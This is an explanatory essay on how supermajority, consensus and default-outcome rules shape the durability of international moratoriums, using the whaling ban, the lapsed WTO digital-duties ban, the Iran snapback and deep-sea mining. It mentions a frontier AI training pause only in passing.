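# How long international bans and pauses last under supermajority and consensus voting, and what this means for a pause on frontier AI training

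## What a moratorium is and how international bodies vote on one

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, and the halt was still in force after the commission's autumn 2026 meeting, according to Alberts's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). A ban on customs duties for digital trade ended in March 2026 after 28 years because the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not agree to renew it, according to Bloomberg's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026).

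Members of both bodies disagreed about whether to continue the ban, and the two bodies had different rules for settling the disagreement. Such rules can decide how long a ban lasts even when most members never change their minds. Governments would face the same choice of rules if they agreed to pause frontier AI training, the training of the most capable AI models, which takes very large amounts of computation.

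### Moratoriums, prohibitions and voluntary halts

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to an activity that the participants mean to review or end later. Participants in a permanent prohibition have no such plan. WTO members had renewed their ban on digital duties every two years since 1998, but at the 2026 conference the United States pressed for a permanent deal, as Bloomberg reported in *WTO Members Debate Five-Year Extension of E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Whether a halt is called a moratorium or a prohibition is a poor guide to how long it will last. The whaling moratorium was open to review from the start and has been in effect for forty years.

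A single state or company can also stop an activity on its own. Iceland's government plans to put a bill for a permanent whaling ban before parliament in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). A later Icelandic parliament could repeal even a permanent ban without asking any other government. A company that suspends its own work can also restart it whenever it chooses. An international moratorium ties the restart to a joint procedure or deadline.

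A ban is durable in law if it stays on the books, and durable in effect if the activity stays stopped. The whaling ban has been more durable in law than in effect. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, and Japan did so after leaving the commission in 2019. Icelandic whalers had caught 80 fin whales in the 2026 season by 9 September. The moratorium also covers only large whales, and campaigners cited in Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* estimate that directed hunts kill more than 100,000 dolphins and small whales a year. Still, Norway, Iceland and Japan are the only countries that have hunted whales commercially in recent years, so the halt is incomplete but substantial.

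On 2 April 2026, days after the WTO's ban on digital duties lapsed, the United States and several other countries promised to temporarily keep exempting one another from the duties, as Kanth reported in *WTO* (2026). By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed to a separate arrangement that bans the duties permanently, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The ban on all members had still not been restored in October, when the WTO's General Council met and took no decision on it, as McLoone noted in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

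How long a moratorium lasts depends largely on the default outcome, meaning what happens under the rules if members make no decision. Commercial whaling stays banned until enough members vote to allow it, so deadlock has kept that ban in place. The ban on digital duties would expire unless members renewed it, and it ended when they deadlocked.

### Majorities and supermajorities

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is a required share above one half, usually two thirds or three quarters. If members cast 60 votes, a simple majority is 31, two thirds is 40 and three quarters is 45. Opponents can block a decision with 30, 21 or 16 votes respectively.

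The same body may use more than one threshold. Under the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law), the whaling commission takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the members voting, but it needs three quarters to change the Schedule, the annex that contains the catch rules, including the moratorium. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains that resolutions need only a simple majority. A resolution in favour of whaling could therefore pass by 31 votes to 29 without legally changing the ban.

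### Consensus and unanimity

A single member can stop a decision under either unanimity or consensus. Unanimity requires a yes from every member, whereas consensus requires only that no member present formally objects, so a member must object to block a decision. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office, add that a request for a vote counts as an objection, and that a state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text. In practice, the chair judges the mood of the meeting. According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the chair usually asks whether there is consensus and declares the matter decided if no member formally objects.

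A member's silence therefore lets a decision pass under consensus but blocks it under unanimity. Absence often has the same effect. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023), a survey of environmental agreements, quotes two treaties that show this. An Arctic agreement on oil spills allows amendments only "by written agreement of all the Parties", and they take effect only after the last government has sent notice that it has completed its domestic procedures, so one government that never replies can hold up an amendment for all the others. A treaty on plant genetic resources, by contrast, allows amendments by "consensus of the Contracting Parties present at the session", so an absent delegation cannot prevent adoption. These terms are not used uniformly, however. Bélanger and Morin code a consensus rule as equivalent to a unanimous vote, and some procedures of either kind count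 only the members present, so the wording of the treaty matters more than the name of the rule.

Under consensus, a single member can block a decision. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 WTO members agreed to extend the ban on digital duties to the end of 2030, and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The United States was a party to the dispute, but if its count is even roughly right, the extension would have passed under a three-quarters rule with dozens of votes to spare. Ebo and Prizeman report that several states have complained that consensus in disarmament talks is effectively a veto.

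A state can also take a milder step than objecting, by letting a text pass but "dissociating" itself from parts of it to signal that it does not accept those parts as binding. The United States did this in July 2025 with four paragraphs of a UN report on the security of information technology.

A member's objection has less power when the other members can call a vote. In September 2024 Russia said it would distance itself from the Pact for the Future, a declaration before the UN General Assembly, unless the Assembly included a Russian amendment. The Assembly's rules permit voting, so Russia could not block the pact alone. Members voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to take no action on the amendment, and then adopted the pact without a vote.

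Some treaties allow a vote when consensus fails. Under UNEP's *Article 9*, from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, members must make every effort to reach consensus on an amendment but can, as a last resort, adopt it by a three-quarters vote. Such a clause is effectively a supermajority rule, since a lone objector can delay the decision but not prevent it.

### Present and voting

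Supermajority rules often count only the members "present and voting". In the ozone convention, this means members who are present and vote yes or no. Members who abstain or are absent don't count toward the total, which can change the result.

Suppose a body has 20 members and lifting a ban takes three quarters of those present and voting, which excludes abstentions. If twelve members vote yes, five vote no and three abstain, the yes votes are 12 out of 17, or about 71 per cent, and the ban stays. If one of the five opponents abstains instead, the yes votes are 12 out of 16, or exactly 75 per cent, and the ban is lifted without any additional yes votes. If the rule counted all 20 members, the yes votes would be 60 per cent in both cases and the ban would stay.

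In 2024 a proposed whale sanctuary failed with 40 votes in favor, 14 against and three abstentions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. It would have passed if one opponent had abstained.

Absences can also prevent a vote, because bodies normally need a quorum, a minimum attendance, before they can decide anything. In 2022, the absence of some governments from the room and the argument about the quorum that followed prevented a vote on the same sanctuary, according to the IWC.

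### Main texts and annexes

It also matters where governments have written the ban down. Many treaties have a main text for lasting obligations and one or more annexes or schedules for the lists, quotas and technical limits that members expect to revise.

Changing a treaty's main text is usually slow. Under the ozone convention, the secretariat must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties adopt it, each government decides whether to ratify it, which often requires approval from its national parliament. The amendment takes effect 90 days after three quarters of the parties have ratified or otherwise accepted it, and only among those that have done so.

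Changes to annexes tend to take effect faster. A change to the whaling Schedule takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies member governments, without ratification. If a government objects within those 90 days, the change is delayed for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments may also object. The change then binds every member except those that objected, and an objector becomes bound only if it withdraws its objection.

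To find out how common such arrangements are, Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. They found 491 amendment procedures in 335 of the agreements, and 163 of these procedures apply only to annexes. Majority voting is more common for annexes. It is enough to adopt a change in 97 of the 163 annex procedures (60 per cent), compared with 139 of the other 328 (42 per cent). The gap is far wider on the right to object. A change binds every party that fails to object under 69 of the annex procedures, but under only five of the main-text procedures.

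If a treaty has no amendment procedure, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply. Adopting an amendment requires the consent of all parties, or of two thirds if they vote at an international conference. A party that does not accept the amendment is not bound by it.

Bélanger and Morin sort nearly all the procedures into four families, according to whether one member can block a change for everyone and whether it can opt out of the change.

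| Family | What one unwilling member can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Stop the change for all members | 34% | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Block adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Stay out, but not block adoption | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | Accept the change or leave the treaty, in most cases | 6% | 1.40 |

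The averages may not mean that easier procedures cause more amendments, because governments presumably choose such procedures for treaties they expect to revise often. The survey also counts all amendments, most of which have nothing to do with lifting a ban. It offers stronger evidence that members give up a common set of obligations in return for easy change. By the time the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, had added 20 substances to its list of 12, India had accepted only eight of the additions, China 11 and Australia none.

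Powerful states tend to keep their veto. Treaties that include the United States or Russia lean towards the Hard Veto. Those that include China lean towards the Soft Majority, partly because China has joined fewer environmental agreements, and mostly large ones, where majority rules are more common.

Some bans rest on a declaration rather than a treaty or an annex. WTO members maintained the ban on digital duties by renewing a ministerial declaration, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) describes. When they failed to renew it, no WTO-wide commitment against the duties remained.

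### What to check

Anyone who wants to judge how long a particular ban will last can work through four points in this order:

1. The default outcome: whether the ban continues or ends if members decide nothing.
2. The lifting threshold: what share of the votes would end or loosen the ban, and whether absent and abstaining members count.
3. The membership: which governments might join, leave or change sides before a vote.
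4. The ways round the vote: whether a government that loses can object, withdraw, claim an exemption or make a separate deal with others.

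## What happens to the ban if members cannot agree

A ban's default outcome depends on whether the treaty or decision sets an end date. A standing ban has no end date and continues until members decide to lift it. An expiring ban ends on its set date unless members decide to renew it.

Under consensus, this difference determines which side a veto helps. In a body of 100 members, one supporter can preserve a standing ban by objecting to a proposal to lift it, and one opponent can end an expiring ban by objecting to its renewal, even if the other 99 members disagree. An expiring ban can end even when every member wants it to continue, if they cannot agree on how long to renew it for. Something close to this happened at the WTO.

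### Twenty-eight years of renewals at the WTO

WTO ministers adopted the ban on digital duties in Geneva on 20 May 1998, when they declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". It applied to software downloads, e-books, video games, and streamed music and films (Malay Mail, *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is*, 2026). Ministers meant the ban to be temporary, and it cost governments little at the time because companies sold few products digitally.

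The ban's expiry date did little harm as long as no member had a reason to object to renewal. The ban lapsed twice in its early years, when the ministerial conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed over other matters before renewing it. According to IISD, members had no real disagreement about the ban itself, and they restored it both times, retrospectively at the Doha conference in 2001 and through the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, in August 2004. The General Council renewed the ban again in December 2019, so it was not at risk when the pandemic threatened to postpone the 2020 conference.

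As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see the ban as a loss of revenue. A 2019 paper from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, put their potential loss at $10 billion for 2017. An OECD study found that governments could largely make up the loss by charging value added tax on imported digital services. India has long opposed the ban, while the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan wanted to make it permanent so that companies could plan ahead. More than 200 business organisations signed a statement calling for an extension.

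Renewal by consensus also gave each member bargaining power. In 2022, India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block the extension, and ministers secured it only in the last days of the conference. Such threats are credible because members almost never use the majority vote that the WTO's founding agreement allows when consensus fails.

Ministers also began to state in their decisions what would happen if they did not renew the ban. Digital Watch's *Renewal or beginning of the end of WTO’s e-commerce moratorium?* reproduces the 2022 and 2024 texts. In 2022 ministers agreed that, if the next conference was delayed beyond 31 March 2024, the ban would expire on that date "unless Ministers or the General Council take a decision to extend". In 2024 they extended it to the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and added that the ban and the work programme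 "will expire on that date". The work programme was a set of WTO discussions on digital trade that had accompanied the ban since 1998. The 2024 text did not mention a further renewal, although members remained free to agree one.

### The bargaining in Yaoundé

Members arrived at the March 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, with four proposals. The United States wanted a permanent ban, and a group that included Switzerland wanted that and a new committee on digital trade. The African, Caribbean and Pacific Group proposed extending the ban to the next conference. Brazil proposed the same extension and a committee.

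The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled out another temporary extension at the start, as Nandi reported in *WTO debates five-year extension of global ban on ecommerce tariffs*. He argued that a temporary extension would not give businesses the certainty they needed. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, replied in effect that members should not keep extending a ban whose scope they had never agreed on.

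The United States then reduced its demand over four days. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade talks, a large number of countries opposed a permanent ban, so the United States asked for a term of at least ten years, and in the final hours for about four. A draft circulated on the last Sunday would have extended the ban to 30 June 2031, and the final draft to 31 December 2030, a term of four years and nine months. India and South Africa also compromised and stopped insisting that the ban end on schedule. Brazil and Turkey would accept two years.

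By the end, the main parties to the dispute were less than three years apart, and all of them were offering to continue the ban for at least two years. The ban ended anyway, because without an agreed text the 2024 decision applied. If ministers had adopted a standing ban in 1998, the same disagreement would have left it in place. But they might never have reached consensus on a standing ban, because governments that doubted the policy could accept it more easily when they knew they would get another say in two years.

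Each side blocked the extension the other wanted. USTR blamed Brazil and Turkey, which did refuse the longer term, but the United States had turned down the usual two-year term that they favoured. Under consensus, either side could have saved the ban by accepting the other's proposed term.

Brazil's objection had little to do with digital trade. After the conference, it signalled it might reconsider if members committed to serious negotiations on agriculture, according to Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter for Canadian farm producers. An expiring ban is useful for this kind of bargaining because it lapses if the member making the demand simply waits. A standing ban would not have needed renewal, so Brazil could not have withheld its consent to gain concessions.

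Turkey's complaint was about the ban itself. Kanth reported in April that it wanted a clear definition of an electronic transmission and agreement on the ban's scope and duration. Since 1998, members had put off deciding what the ban covers. On a broad reading, it covers both the data that carry a film and the value of the film. Indonesia reads it as covering only the data, and has created a tariff category for some digital goods on that basis. The US proposal would have written the broad reading into the decision, so members could not have accepted its longer ban without also accepting that reading.

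### The companion moratorium on non-violation complaints

A second WTO moratorium lapsed at the same conference. Members had long agreed not to bring two kinds of complaint, "non-violation" and "situation" complaints, under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. In most WTO disputes, one member accuses another of breaking a rule. In a non-violation complaint, which the WTO's agreements on goods and services also allow, a member argues that a legal measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect. A situation complaint can rest on almost any other circumstance with the same effect.

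Developing countries valued this protection mainly for public health. Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO’s Geneva meeting* gives the example of a compulsory licence, which is a government's permission to make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent. WTO rules permit such licences, but without the moratorium another member could still challenge one.

The United States considered the second moratorium, on complaints, harmful, but it offered as part of a package to extend it for as long as the ban on digital duties, according to Barloon's *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026), a set of statements by the US ambassador to the WTO. In principle, the pairing gave both camps a reason to settle, since each would lose a moratorium it wanted if the talks failed. But when they failed, the United States also got rid of a moratorium it disliked, so deadlock hurt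 it less than it would have if the digital ban had stood alone. India, which supported the complaints moratorium, lost it because members could not agree on how long to extend the ban on digital duties.

### What WTO members have done since the lapse

The conference chair asked members to keep the package open until the General Council met in May. Turkey dropped its objection at that meeting, and delegates applauded, according to unnamed participants cited in Kanth's *Trade* (2026). Brazil apparently did not speak on the first day, and it did not change its position. That left Brazil as the only known holdout, but under consensus one objection is enough to block a decision. Barloon told members that the US offer would close when the meeting ended.

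Governments that wanted the ban have since rebuilt parts of it among themselves, in two separate groups.

The United States leads one of these pacts, which began with the temporary promise of 2 April. From 8 May, its members committed not to charge one another duties on electronic transmissions. Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* counted 19 members at the launch, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Argentina, and IISD counted 23 later in May. The members set no end date. The head of the International Chamber of Commerce called the pact a temporary fix.

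The other group is larger, and the United States is not in it. Its members spent several years negotiating an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which includes a permanent ban on the duties among themselves. They wanted to add it to the WTO's rulebook, but this also requires consensus, which they could not get. In Yaoundé they decided to apply it through interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) puts the group at 67 participants, about 40 per cent of the WTO's membership, while the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers key outcomes from the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* gives 66.

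Some WTO members have objected even to this workaround. In July India and Pakistan asked what authority the group had to use WTO staff and the WTO's director-general, who had agreed to be the agreement's depositary (the official who receives governments' ratifications). Pakistan said it did not object to the agreement's substance. The United States said that the deal was not a WTO agreement, and in October it criticised the director-general for accepting the role, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported. The EU replied that nothing in WTO law prevented the director-general from accepting it. The EU also said, in the EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), that only restoring the ban for all members would work in the long term.

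Members do not look close to restoring the ban, though the General Council could do so at any meeting, as it did in 2004. On 30 November the director-general told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

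The activity may stay stopped for a while even after a ban lapses. IISD does not expect governments to start charging duties immediately, because customs authorities would struggle to identify and value a download. It suspects that this difficulty did more than the ban to prevent duties for 28 years. Members could never enforce the ban through WTO dispute settlement, because it rested on ministerial declarations, which the dispute system does not cover. The absence of duties since March is therefore weak evidence that members will keep to a lapsed ban out of habit, and an activity that is easy to restart and immediately profitable would be a harder test.

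### Standing bans under the biodiversity convention

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1992, also decide by consensus. They have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so in practice a single party can block a decision. Two of their decisions have worked as standing bans.

The first concerns crops engineered to produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed each season. Companies and public researchers patented methods of doing this in the 1990s, and critics called it "Terminator" technology. In May 2000 the parties met in Nairobi and recommended that governments not approve field tests of such crops until scientific data could justify them, or commercial use until scientists had assessed the ecological and social effects under strict controls.

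The parties set no end date, so the recommendation needs no renewal, and governments that wanted to loosen it had to persuade all the others. At a preparatory meeting in Granada in January 2006, Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported language that would have opened the way to assessing the technology case by case. Opponents feared that this would turn a general halt into a series of national approvals. When the full conference met in Curitiba, Brazil, in March, many developing countries opposed the new language and farmers' groups protested outside. The parties dropped it and reaffirmed the decision of 2000. The opponents may well have had a majority, but one firm objection would have been enough to block the change.

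The second decision concerns geoengineering, meaning large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In Nagoya in October 2010, the parties invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small-scale research in controlled settings, and they reaffirmed the decision in 2016.

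Both halts end when a condition is met rather than on a set date, and the parties named nobody to certify that it has been met. The conference cannot easily declare a halt over, since every party would have to go along. But a single government could decide for itself that the science is now adequate, and the convention gives the others no ready way to overrule it.

The decisions have little legal force in any case. The parties used the word "recommended" in 2000 and "invited" in 2010, and such decisions do not normally bind governments. The United States, home to much of the relevant industry and research, has never joined the convention. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, which is a party, and nobody stopped the launch. In January 2023 Mexico's government announced a ban on such experiments, citing the convention's moratorium.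 The 2010 decision thus gave a willing government grounds to act, but only after the launch.

Consensus has kept both decisions formally in place for many years, but their practical effect is less clear. No company has brought sterile-seed crops to market, but public hostility and national laws, including those of India and Brazil, also discouraged companies from trying. Weak wording probably also helped the decisions survive, since a government that can ignore a recommendation has little reason to push for its repeal.

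### Rules that take effect unless members stop them

Negotiators can also reverse the consensus rule, so that a measure goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it. The WTO does this in trade disputes. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel to examine US tariffs on Brazilian goods, according to Jovem Pan's *EUA barram 1ª tentativa do Brasil de levar tarifaço de Trump*. One objection is enough to stop a first request. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, due on 17 December, members can prevent the panel only by consensus, and Brazil is unlikely to join a consensus against its own complaint. A US refusal can therefore delay the panel by only a few weeks, whereas Brazil's refusal helped end the WTO's ban on digital duties. Some applications for seabed mining can likewise succeed unless members vote them down.

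The UN Security Council used a reversed default for its sanctions on Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council ended its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal. They could not rely on an ordinary Council resolution, because it needs nine of 15 votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Either Russia or China could have blocked the resolution to protect Iran.

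The negotiators therefore reversed the question, in a procedure known as "snapback", which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231. It worked as follows:

1. A state taking part in the nuclear deal notified the Council that it believed Iran was in significant breach.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
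3. If the Council adopted no such resolution in time, the old sanctions came back into force.

In the second step, a permanent member could use its veto only to help bring the sanctions back, by blocking the resolution that would have kept them lifted.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

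The snapback procedure was itself temporary. The Council's provisions on the nuclear deal, including the power to restore sanctions in this way, were due to end on 18 October 2025. The three European governments acted about seven weeks before that date.

A reversed default also left room for dispute over who could trigger it and whether governments would comply. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, but 13 of the Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right, and the Council did not act on the US notification. In 2025, Iran, Russia and China maintained that the European notification was invalid and that the sanctions had no legal force. The procedure could formally restore the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections, but it could not make either country apply them.

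### How the EU changed its own default

Members can sometimes replace an unfavourable default while a ban is in force. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 member states had to agree to renew every six months, so one refusal could have released the money. Hungary and Slovakia had repeatedly threatened to veto sanctions.

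On 12 December 2025 the other governments changed the legal basis of the freeze by adopting a regulation under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency measures in response to economic difficulties. The regulation prohibited transfers of the assets back to the Russian central bank and had no six-monthly deadline.

Article 122 requires only a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against and lost. Either of these small states could previously have ended the freeze alone in any January or July, but now they cannot do so even together. Ending it would now take a proposal from the European Commission and a qualified majority of governments.

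Hungary's government called the move unlawful, arguing that it used an economic provision to get around the unanimity rule in foreign policy. The EU replied that releasing the money would have threatened Europe's economy while the war continued. Both arguments have some merit, and changing a ban's default on a contested legal basis may leave the ban open to challenge in court. The change also covered only the central bank's assets. The EU's other sanctions on Russia still had to be renewed regularly. A week later, EU leaders could not agree to lend the frozen money to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion instead.

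The EU had a second procedure with a lower voting threshold, and enough governments were willing to use it before the next renewal came due. WTO members that supported the digital ban had no comparable procedure. They could make agreements among themselves, but no provision let a large majority bind Brazil.

| Case | Default outcome if members did not decide | Who could use deadlock to get their way | Result |
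|---|---|---|---|
| WTO ban on digital duties | Ban ends | Any member unhappy with the terms of renewal | Lapsed in March 2026 |
| WTO moratorium on non-violation complaints | Moratorium ends and complaints become possible | Any member unhappy with the terms of renewal | Lapsed in March 2026 |
| Biodiversity convention, sterile seeds | Halt continues | Any party that wanted to keep it | Survived the 2006 attempt to loosen it |
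| Biodiversity convention, geoengineering | Halt continues | Any party that wanted to keep it | Reaffirmed in 2016, with weak legal force |
| UN sanctions on Iran, after a snapback notification | Sanctions return | Any permanent Council member that wanted them back | Returned in September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China rejected them |
| EU freeze on Russian central bank assets, before December 2025 | Freeze ends | Any of the 27 member states that wanted it to end | Renewed every six months under threat of a veto |
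| The same freeze, under the December 2025 regulation | Freeze continues | A group of states large enough to deny a qualified majority for ending it | Replaced the six-monthly renewal, over two votes against |

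## Bodies where permission is granted unless members vote against it

A supermajority rule usually protects a standing ban, since the members who want to lift it have to find the extra votes. Some treaties instead require a supermajority to refuse permission, which helps whoever wants to start the activity. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the seabed beyond national waters, has such a rule. More than a quarter of its members want a pause on deep-sea mining, but they would need a very large majority to refuse even one mining plan recommended by the Authority's technical experts.

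### How the Seabed Authority votes on a mining plan

The Authority exists under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of humankind. Companies are mostly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the Pacific floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority, first to explore and later to mine commercially, which the treaty calls exploitation.

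Developed countries objected to the convention's original mining terms, and governments revised them in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The Legal and Technical Commission, which now has 41 members, reviews the plan in each application and can recommend it by a simple majority of those voting. The 36-state Council then decides.

Four Council seats go to major consumers or importers of the metals, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same metals from their own territory. Six go to developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and 18 are allocated by region. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth.

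If consensus fails, the Council decides most questions of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block the decision. But when the technical commission has recommended a plan, the Council "shall approve" the recommendation unless two thirds of members present and voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject the plan. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the recommendation is "deemed to have been approved".

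The table shows how this works when all 36 members vote.

| Technical commission's advice | Council vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 23 to reject, 13 to approve | Approved, because rejection needs 24 |
| Approve | 24 to reject, 12 to approve, with a majority for rejection in every chamber | Rejected |
| Approve | 34 to reject, 2 to approve, both from the same four-member chamber | Approved, because that chamber is tied |
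| Approve | No decision before the deadline | Approved |
| Reject, or no advice | 23 to approve, 13 to reject | Not approved, because approval needs 24 |

The 34 to 2 case requires only two governments in the same four-seat chamber. In 2027 Norway and Russia will hold two of the four seats in the consumers' chamber, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). If both supported a recommended plan, the other 34 members of the Council could not reject it.

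The technical commission therefore has unusual power, because its recommendation changes the default from refusal to approval. If all its members vote, 21 can recommend a mining plan, and in principle those 21 and two governments could get it approved against the other 34 governments on the Council. But the commission is supposed to recommend only plans that meet the Authority's requirements, and nobody has yet tested the procedure on commercial mining. The Council can extend the 60 days, but this only postpones the default.

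The rule probably made sense to the governments that negotiated it, because they wanted industrialised countries to join. A company that spends years exploring a site would want protection against being refused permission afterwards for political reasons.

### The two-year rule

The Council has adopted rules for exploration but not for commercial mining. The convention requires it to adopt such rules by consensus, so one objection can hold them up, whereas 23 would not be enough to stop a recommended plan.

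Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, using the convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request on 25 June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. IISD noted that the deadline passed on 9 July 2023 before the rules were finished.

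Members disagree about what the Council would have to do if an application arrived now. Some read "shall" as obliging it to approve the plan, while others think the duty to "consider" a plan lets it refuse. The Council did not settle the question in 2023, but it declared that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules (International Seabed Authority, 2023). It also agreed that if a company applied before the rules were in place, members would take up the meaning of the two-year rule as a priority and try to decide at their next meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023).

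The 2023 declaration is the closest thing the Authority has to a moratorium, but it did not amend the 1994 Agreement. The Agreement still requires a plan to be considered and provisionally approved, and it still counts silence as approval.

The Council then aimed to finish the rules in 2025 and missed that date too. At its July 2026 session it asked the secretariat to draft a new roadmap, and it scheduled further talks for March and July 2027. Nauru complained that there was still no clear deadline, five years after its request.

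### Why the pause coalition cannot adopt a pause

By the end of the July 2026 meetings, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo announced their support during the session. The 46 also include France, Germany, Brazil and Chile.

The Authority has 172 members, including the EU, so the coalition's 46 votes are still well short of a majority. Low attendance reduces the number of votes it needs. Only 85 states attended the July meeting of the Assembly, the body in which all members sit. If consensus fails, the Assembly needs two thirds of those present and voting, which is 57 votes if 85 states vote. The coalition would be 11 short even if all its members voted. But abstentions do not count, so its 46 votes would be enough if no more than 23 states voted no.

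Winning a vote in the Assembly would still not be enough, because on any matter that also falls within the Council's powers, the Assembly must base its decision on a Council recommendation and send the matter back if it disagrees. In the Council, a pause would need 24 votes if all 36 members took part, and three votes against it in a four-member chamber could block it. Members also prefer deferring a question to voting on it. In July they could not agree even to begin the review of the Authority's work that the convention requires every five years.

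The legal basis for a pause is also disputed. Nauru argues that the convention and the 1994 Agreement provide none, and that precaution does not justify an indefinite prohibition. Supporters of a pause cite the Authority's duty to protect the marine environment and how little scientists know about deep-sea ecosystems. Nauru has a point about the text, which contains detailed procedures for approving mining but none for suspending it altogether. But the convention also contains the duty to protect the environment, which gives members good grounds for insisting on strict rules before anyone mines.

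### Why mining has not begun

The Authority had 21 exploration contracts in force in March 2026 but has never authorised commercial mining (Research Institute for Sustainability, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026). No mining plan has reached a Council vote, so the default in favour of approval has never been applied to one. In July, delegates were still discussing what had to be in place before the first application.

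The unfinished rules seem to discourage companies from applying. In July, the chair of the technical commission told the Council that many contractors were spending much less than projected and blamed the lack of a framework for mining. Even a company with provisional approval would not know its royalties, environmental limits or liability for damage. Investors would also have to consider the risk of lawsuits. Nodule mining is also unproven at commercial scale, which may be another reason for the lack of applications.

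The Authority's rules do favour a contractor that applies to extend an exploration contract. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must grant the extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to do the work but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. In July the Council extended NORI's contract, as the technical commission had recommended, although Greenpeace had urged members to use the decision to respond to the company's plans under US law. France, Germany and several other supporters of a pause asked only that the extension not prejudge a separate inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

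### The American licensing route

The United States has never joined the convention, so it can license mining in international waters without withdrawing first. It relies on its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. In March 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced it would apply under that law, and in April President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up its reviews.

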